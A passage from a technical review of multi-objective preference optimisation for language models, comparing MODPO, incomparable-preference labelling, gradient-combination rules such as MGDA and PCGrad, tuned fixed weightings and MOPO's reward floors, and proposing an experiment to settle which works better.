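MODPO restores strength of preference only for the objectives that supply margins. If the data has a single label favouring $A$ on objective 1, the loss keeps falling as $z$ grows, and the label is the same whether $A$ leads by 4 or by 1. Zhou and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by labelling the pairs at random and putting every objective's reward into the margin. With half the labels favouring each response, the loss is smallest when $z$ equals the full weighted reward gap. They used it to train for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, for which they had reward models but no preference pairs.

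MODPO needs a reward model for every objective except the one that supplies labels. Errors in these models matter more when $w_1$ is small, because the loss divides the margin by $w_1$. With $w_1=0.1$ and $w_2=0.9$, an error of 0.3 in the second objective's reward gap shifts the log-odds by 2.7. MODPO also needs a new training run for every set of weights, although the runs can share reward models.

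Each run takes fewer GPU-hours than reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues report that training a model on helpfulness and harmlessness took 4.0 GPU-hours, compared with 13.8 for RLHF on a weighted reward. For long answers to factual questions, training took 9.4 GPU-hours, compared with 34.0 for RLHF. These figures cover training the language model but not the shared reward models.

In one experiment, reward models supplied the preference labels so that the same models could score the results fairly. MODPO produced better fronts than DPO loss weighting or DPO soups at both values of $\beta$ tested, and its fronts were at least as good as RLHF's. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the lead over loss weighting to learning one objective at a time, since two sets of noisy labels may interfere with each other. Losing information about preference strength is another plausible cause, and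 the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Reward margins don't remove the conflict. When Li and colleagues raised the share of conflicting pairs in their SIPO study, MODPO's Pareto front fell too.

### A label for incomparable responses

Another option is to let annotators decline to pick a winner. Annotators who weigh several objectives at once may be unable to choose between two responses, and developers commonly discard such pairs. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the inability to choose as information about a conflict between objectives. Annotators can say that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent or the two are incomparable.

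They extend Bradley–Terry with a score for each answer. Let $\delta$ be the list of $A$'s leads on $d$ objectives. The scores are

$$h_{A} = \tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i, \qquad h_{B} = -\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = a, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt d\,\mathrm{std}(\delta) + b$$

where $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$ are constants that describe the annotator, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The last score is high when the leads differ widely. With $\delta=(4,-0.5)$, $a=1$, $b=0$ and $\gamma=1$, the model predicts "incomparable" 74% of the time and "$A$ is better" 18% of the time.

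This makes the reward model harder to train. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in $\delta$, but Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for all four answers has a loss that is convex in $\delta$. Training produces a separate reward for each objective, so a developer still has to decide how to weigh them.

### The three kinds of method compared

When two objectives prefer different responses in a pair, DPO on a fixed dataset can only shift probability between the responses in that dataset. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses and may produce a third one that scores well on both objectives. Either a weighted reward or a gradient-combination rule can then reinforce it.

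| | Reward-side methods | Gradient-combination rules | Data methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A reward per objective for each sampled response | A gradient per objective for each batch | Preference pairs labelled on each objective, often with reward models |
| Point of intervention | Before the policy gradient | After the separate gradients, before the parameter update | Before training or between rounds |
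| Extra cost | Usually small once the rewards exist | Usually one backward pass per objective, plus memory or extra computation for inner products | Small for filtering; larger for generating and checking new responses |
| Control over the trade-off | Direct, through weights, limits or the design of the reward | None in MGDA; through weights in PCGrad and CAGrad, though the rule can override them | Indirect; filtering can narrow the range of trade-offs that weights can reach |
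| Fully conflicting pair | The weighted reward gaps decide which response wins, and sampling may find a better one | Under DPO, the rule can favour one label over the other or make no update | Developers can drop the pair, add a dominating response or label the pair incomparable |

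## Do gradient-combination rules beat well-chosen fixed weights?

A language model that samples its responses can mix two behaviours, which removes inward bends in the Pareto front. This makes the usual argument for gradient-combination rules weaker for language models, because that argument is that a weighted sum misses trade-offs where the front bends inward.

### Which trade-offs weights can reach

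Let $J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r_i]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be the penalised reward on objective $i$. Take two policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, and let $\pi_t$ answer like the first with probability $t$ and like the second otherwise. Average reward is linear in the response probabilities and the KL divergence is convex in them, so for every objective

$$J_i(\pi_t) \ge t\,J_i(\pi_A) + (1-t)\,J_i(\pi_B)$$

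The mixture scores at least as high on each objective as the average of the two policies' scores, so the front cannot bend inward. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises the weighted sum for some non-negative weights, by the supporting hyperplane theorem for convex sets.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result for reinforcement learning without the KL penalty. If policies may be random, varying the weights over strictly positive values finds all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others. If some weights are zero, the maximisers can also include policies that are only weakly Pareto-optimal. No other policy is better than these on every objective, but one may be better on some and equal on the rest.

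The result fails for deterministic policies, which always give the same response to a given prompt. In an example by Qiu and colleagues, four options have rewards of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.3). No other option is better than the fourth on both rewards, yet no choice of weights selects it. (Qiu and colleagues name the third as the missed option, but the fourth is better on both rewards.) A random policy can outperform the fourth option on both rewards by choosing the first option 35% of the time and the second otherwise, which gives (0.675, 0.325) on average. The deterministic case applies to language models when developers turn sampling off and always take the most likely token.

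Fixed weights may also give little control over a trade-off they can reach. If two responses have rewards of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), equal weights score every mixture of them the same, and any other weights make the best policy always choose one response. A KL penalty makes this switch gradual. With a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the best policy chooses the second with probability $\sigma(0.6(2w-1)/\beta)$, where $w$ is the weight on the first reward. At $\beta=0.1$, raising $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 moves that probability from 23% to 77%. At $\beta=0.01$, the same change happens between $w=0.49$ and $w=0.51$, so a coarse search over $w$ could find only the extremes.

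This may explain a toy result in favour of adaptive weights. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that can fish or gather wood. With ordinary PPO at nine fixed weightings, one reward dominated every solution, while their method, MOC, followed the requested proportions. MOC adds a penalty on the distance between the average rewards and the user's preference vector, then uses MGDA to balance that penalty against the weighted sum. The front is probably nearly straight because the agent only divides its time between two jobs, so the penalty may account for more of the improvement than MGDA does.

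The DPO loss $-\log\sigma(z)$ is convex in $z$ because its second derivative, $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$, is positive. If every response had its own adjustable logit, $z$ would be linear in the logits, and fixed weights would again reach the whole front, at least weakly.

Real networks share parameters between responses, so a mixture of two attainable policies may not itself be attainable. The losses are also not convex in the parameters, so training may stop at a poor point. If fixed weights fail, the cause is therefore the network or the optimisation, not the shape of the objectives.

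### What a small network puts out of reach

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, show how a network's limited capacity can create trade-offs that no fixed weights reach. They study linear networks that predict $k$ quantities from the same inputs through a shared layer of width $q$. If $q\ge k$, the network can fit every task as well as any linear model could, so the front is a single point, which any choice of weights reaches. If $q<k$, the tasks have to share limited capacity, so improving the fit on one can worsen the fit on another.

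For $q=1$ and $q=k-1$, they prove that the attainable results form $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces. A balanced Pareto-optimal point can lie in a valley where surfaces meet, and no weighted sum has its optimum there. For $q=1$, weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. Under technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary.

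The condition is harder to meet with more tasks. With two tasks, flipping one sign is always enough. If the signs of the correlations were independent coin flips, the condition would hold with probability 1/2 for three tasks and 1/64 for five. Many alignment experiments use only two objectives, where this model predicts no gap.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three tasks from SARCOS, a dataset of robot-arm movements, using a shared layer of width 1. They trained 100,000 models, each with random weights on the task losses. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the Pareto front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. MGDA and a variant that needs less compute reached balanced points in the middle.

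Hu and colleagues also give a remedy that keeps fixed weights. It trains two networks and chooses between them at random for each input, which makes the front convex again. A developer could do the same with two language models, but would have to store both. The theory covers only linear networks, and they do not claim that MGDA or any other rule works best everywhere.

### The sceptics' experiments

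The strongest evidence against the rules came from multi-task learning. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared the unweighted sum of losses with MGDA, PCGrad and several other rules. They ran every method through the same code, chose models on validation data and reported test results. Several earlier papers had reported validation results, which makes overfitting harder to detect.

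| Benchmark | Tasks | Result | Cost relative to the plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-MNIST | 2 digit-recognition tasks | no clear winner in 10 runs | plain sum among the fastest |
| CelebA | 40 facial attributes | no rule consistently better in 3 runs | PCGrad about 35 times as slow |
| Cityscapes | labelling street scenes and estimating depth | no rule clearly better | PCGrad 1.3 times, others 1.6 to 2.3 times |
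| Meta-World MT50 | 50 robot-control tasks | no rule significantly better | over a week for PCGrad, MGDA and GradDrop, against about 15 hours |

Ordinary tuning accounts for much of this result. On CelebA, Kurin and colleagues tuned the weight decay for each method and added dropout, and the plain sum then did better than earlier papers had reported. In robot control, where earlier work had found PCGrad ahead, they stabilised training with a larger replay buffer, a penalty on the policy network's parameters and better reward normalisation. PCGrad's lead then disappeared on the ten-task version of Meta-World.

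Gradient-combination rules may act partly as regularisers, which limit overfitting. MGDA and two-task PCGrad can stop at points where the total loss could still fall. With more than two tasks, PCGrad's random projection order also makes its weights random. On CelebA without other regularisation, the rules delayed overfitting much as weight decay did for the plain sum of losses. GradDrop randomly removes gradient entries whose signs conflict, but a version that ignored the signs gave very similar results.

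Overlapping confidence intervals from three runs can't show that two methods perform equally well, and the tasks tested differ from preference objectives. On CelebA, training on the plain sum of the losses without regularisation drove every task's training loss towards its minimum, so the tasks hardly competed. But when two preference objectives rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders, their DPO losses can't both reach their minimum, even with a larger network.

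A second 2022 study, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights and found that weighted sums matched gradient-combination rules across language and vision tasks, in both training and test performance. It attributed earlier claims of improvement partly to faulty evaluation and under-tuned baselines. Its experiments covered only supervised learning, and it left reinforcement learning as an open question.

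### What it costs to find good weights

The practical argument for gradient-combination rules is that good fixed weights take a lot of compute to find. A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. The best weights may also change during training, and a search over fixed weights cannot find a schedule of changing weights.

The rules also lengthen training. In the MT50 experiment, a developer could have trained at least 11 weighted sums in the time one PCGrad run took. The overhead is smaller in reinforcement learning for language models, where ORPG adds an estimated 40% to training time, less than one more weighted-sum run would take.

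*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the best fixed weights changed little with a network's depth and width. For one pair of image datasets, the best weight stayed between 0.2 and 0.4. If the same holds for language models, developers could choose weights on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, instead look for weights within a single run. They first trained 19 weighted sums with different weights and checked which measurements went with good results. The better weights gave the tasks' gradients more similar lengths, measured for two tasks by

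$$\frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2}$$

where each gradient already includes its weight. The measure is 1 when the lengths are equal. The angle between the gradients didn't distinguish good weights from bad ones in the same way, since weighting a loss changes only its gradient's length. For the running example, $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, equal lengths require a weight of 0.26 on objective 1. That is inside the range from 1/5 to 1/3 in which both objectives improve.

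In an initial exploration phase, AutoScale repeatedly updates the weights to optimise such a measure. It then averages the last few sets of weights and keeps that average fixed for the rest of training. A gradient-combination rule may therefore be useful for choosing fixed weights, without running for the whole of training.

Their comparison also shows that equal weights can perform much worse than well-chosen ones. They measured the average drop in performance compared with training a separate network for each task. On three Cityscapes tasks, the drop was 10.6% with equal weights and 12.1% with GradNorm, a rule that balances gradient lengths. The best of 20 searched weightings was 1.4% better than the separate networks. On NuScenes, a driving dataset, performance fell 1.1% with equal weights and 5.6% with MGDA, but rose 0.4% with the searched weights. Reporting the best of 20 overstates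 the weighted sum's performance if the same data were used to choose and evaluate the weights, but luck is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between equal and searched weights on Cityscapes.

### How well the alignment studies test the question

Experiments on language models rarely include a weighted sum whose weights someone has searched for. The table compares the designs of five studies.

| Study | Objectives | Parameters | Weighted-sum baseline | What graded the results |
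|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO, by Li and colleagues | 2 | 7 billion | adaptive weights starting at one half; fixed weights only in the P-GAPO test | the training reward models, then GPT-4o |
| RACO, by Chen and colleagues | 2 | 4 and 8 billion | fixed weights, the same as RACO's | label margins, scoring models and GPT-5.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled, by Vári-Kakas and colleagues | 4 | 0.5 and 2 billion | equal weights | GPT-4o |
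| PAMA, by He and Maghsudi | 2 | 125 million and 7 billion | a weighted sum of rewards | the training rewards |
| The interference study by Lu and Jiang | 3 | 1.5 to 8 billion | equal weights | fixed rules, on test problems |

If a gradient-combination rule beats equal weights, that shows only that some other weighting was better. RACO's comparison with a weighted sum at the same weights is more informative, but RACO can override the user's weights. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.7 might produce the same model as RACO with 0.8, so the fair comparison is between whole Pareto fronts.

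A method can score higher just because it was tuned more. Suppose two methods are equally good, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If researchers try five settings of one method and report the best, it will score about 1.2 points higher on average than a single run of the other. This is a reason for caution about both RACO, whose developers tuned an extra setting, and a weighted sum that has had 20 trials.

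Scoring methods with the same reward models used to train them favours the method that best exploits those models' errors, which may not be the one that best handles conflicting objectives. Repeated training runs also make comparisons more reliable, so ORPG's three runs per method on helpfulness and harmlessness are better evidence than PAMA's single seed at 7 billion parameters.

Most of these models have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. If limited capacity causes part of the conflict, as in Hu and colleagues' linear networks, the rules will help larger models less than they help these.

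### MOPO: setting floors in place of weights

Developers can also avoid choosing weights by setting a minimum for all objectives but one. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced a method of this kind, MOPO, and Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, develops it in a thesis chapter. It works from preference pairs without a reward model. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ beats a typical response in the data on the main objective, and $q_k(y)$ the same probability for secondary objective $k$. MOPO solves

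$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[p(y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[q_k(y)] \ge b_k \text{ for every } k$$

where $b_k$ is the floor and $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The solution has the form

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y)+\sum_k\lambda_k q_k(y)}{\tau}\Big)$$

As in Safe RLHF, each multiplier $\lambda_k$ grows only until the policy meets the corresponding floor. The resulting policy is optimal for a weighted sum of win probabilities, so setting floors is another way of choosing the weights and does not reach trade-offs that weights miss.

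For example, suppose response $A$ has win probabilities of 0.9 on the main objective and 0.2 on the secondary one, and response $B$ has 0.3 and 0.7. The reference model gives each response a probability of 50%, and $\tau=0.1$. Without a floor, the policy chooses $A$ more than 99% of the time. A floor of 0.5 on the secondary objective limits $A$'s probability to 40%, which requires $\lambda\approx1.28$. A weighted sum with 44% of the weight on the main objective gives the same policy if $\tau$ shrinks in proportion, but to set the floor, the developer needs to know only the minimum they will accept on the secondary objective.

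In practice, the floors are less firm than they are in the formula. MOPO applies each floor to a pessimistic estimate of the win probability, to allow for errors in limited data, but it also resets the floors at regular intervals to a fraction of what a recent policy achieved. If that fraction is 0.9 and the policy drops to its floor each time, a secondary objective can fall to about 35% of its starting level after ten resets.

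Agnihotri uses toy problems to argue that weighted sums miss much of the Pareto front. In the first, the output is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, and the two rewards for a given prompt vary as $\sqrt y-y$ and $-y^2$. Both are concave in $y$, so changing the weights reaches every trade-off. The DPO baseline missed most of the front because it used a single weighting. In the second, the rewards for a prompt with $x=0$ are $y^2$ and $-\log(1+y)$, and a weighted sum does miss the middle outputs. However, choosing 0 and 1 half the time each gives average rewards of 0.5 and −0.35, which are both better than the 0.25 and −0.41 from always choosing 0.5.

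The language-model experiments are better designed than most. They cover five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, average results over five runs, and use public reward models only for grading. With Zephyr-7B as the base model, MOPO scored 0.53 on helpfulness and 0.51 on harmlessness, compared with 0.35 and 0.33 for MODPO, the weighted baseline. PARM, a single model that takes the user's weights as input, scored 0.45 and 0.48. With Mistral-7B, PARM scored slightly higher than MOPO on helpfulness and the same on harmlessness.

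These results don't isolate the effect of the floors, because MOPO also periodically replaces its reference model with a recent policy. This means it can move further from the starting model than DPO methods with a fixed reference. Testing an ordinary weighted sum with the same moving reference would show how much of the gain comes from the moving reference.

### An experiment that would settle the question

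A decisive test would compare four ways of training on the same data, from the same starting model:

1. A gradient-combination rule, such as PCGrad or CAGrad.
2. A weighted sum with fixed weights, chosen on validation data at several trade-offs.
3. A weighted sum with the weights fixed at the rule's average coefficients.
4. A weighted sum that uses the rule's recorded coefficients in random order.

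The first two should get the same total computing budget, including tuning, so the weighted sum could use the time saved on backward passes to search for weights. The last two help explain any benefit from the rule. If fixed average coefficients did as well as the rule, changing the weights during training would bring no benefit. If only the shuffled coefficients matched it, the benefit would come from varying the weights, as in Kurin and colleagues' account, rather than from responding to conflict. Lu and Jiang ran a test of the third kind for their reward-side method, COVER, with mixed results.

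Each method would need its own learning rate, because the rules change the length of the update as well as its direction. Researchers should compare models at similar KL divergence from the starting model and have them graded by people or judges that played no part in training. They would need about 16 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the run-to-run standard deviation, and four for a difference twice that size.

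The experiment should include at least three objectives that conflict with one another, and it should vary the model's capacity. One way to vary capacity with little compute is to train low-rank adapters, small sets of added parameters, at several ranks. If Hu and colleagues' result holds for language models, gradient-combination rules should help most with many objectives and a low rank, and their lead over fixed weights should shrink as the rank grows.
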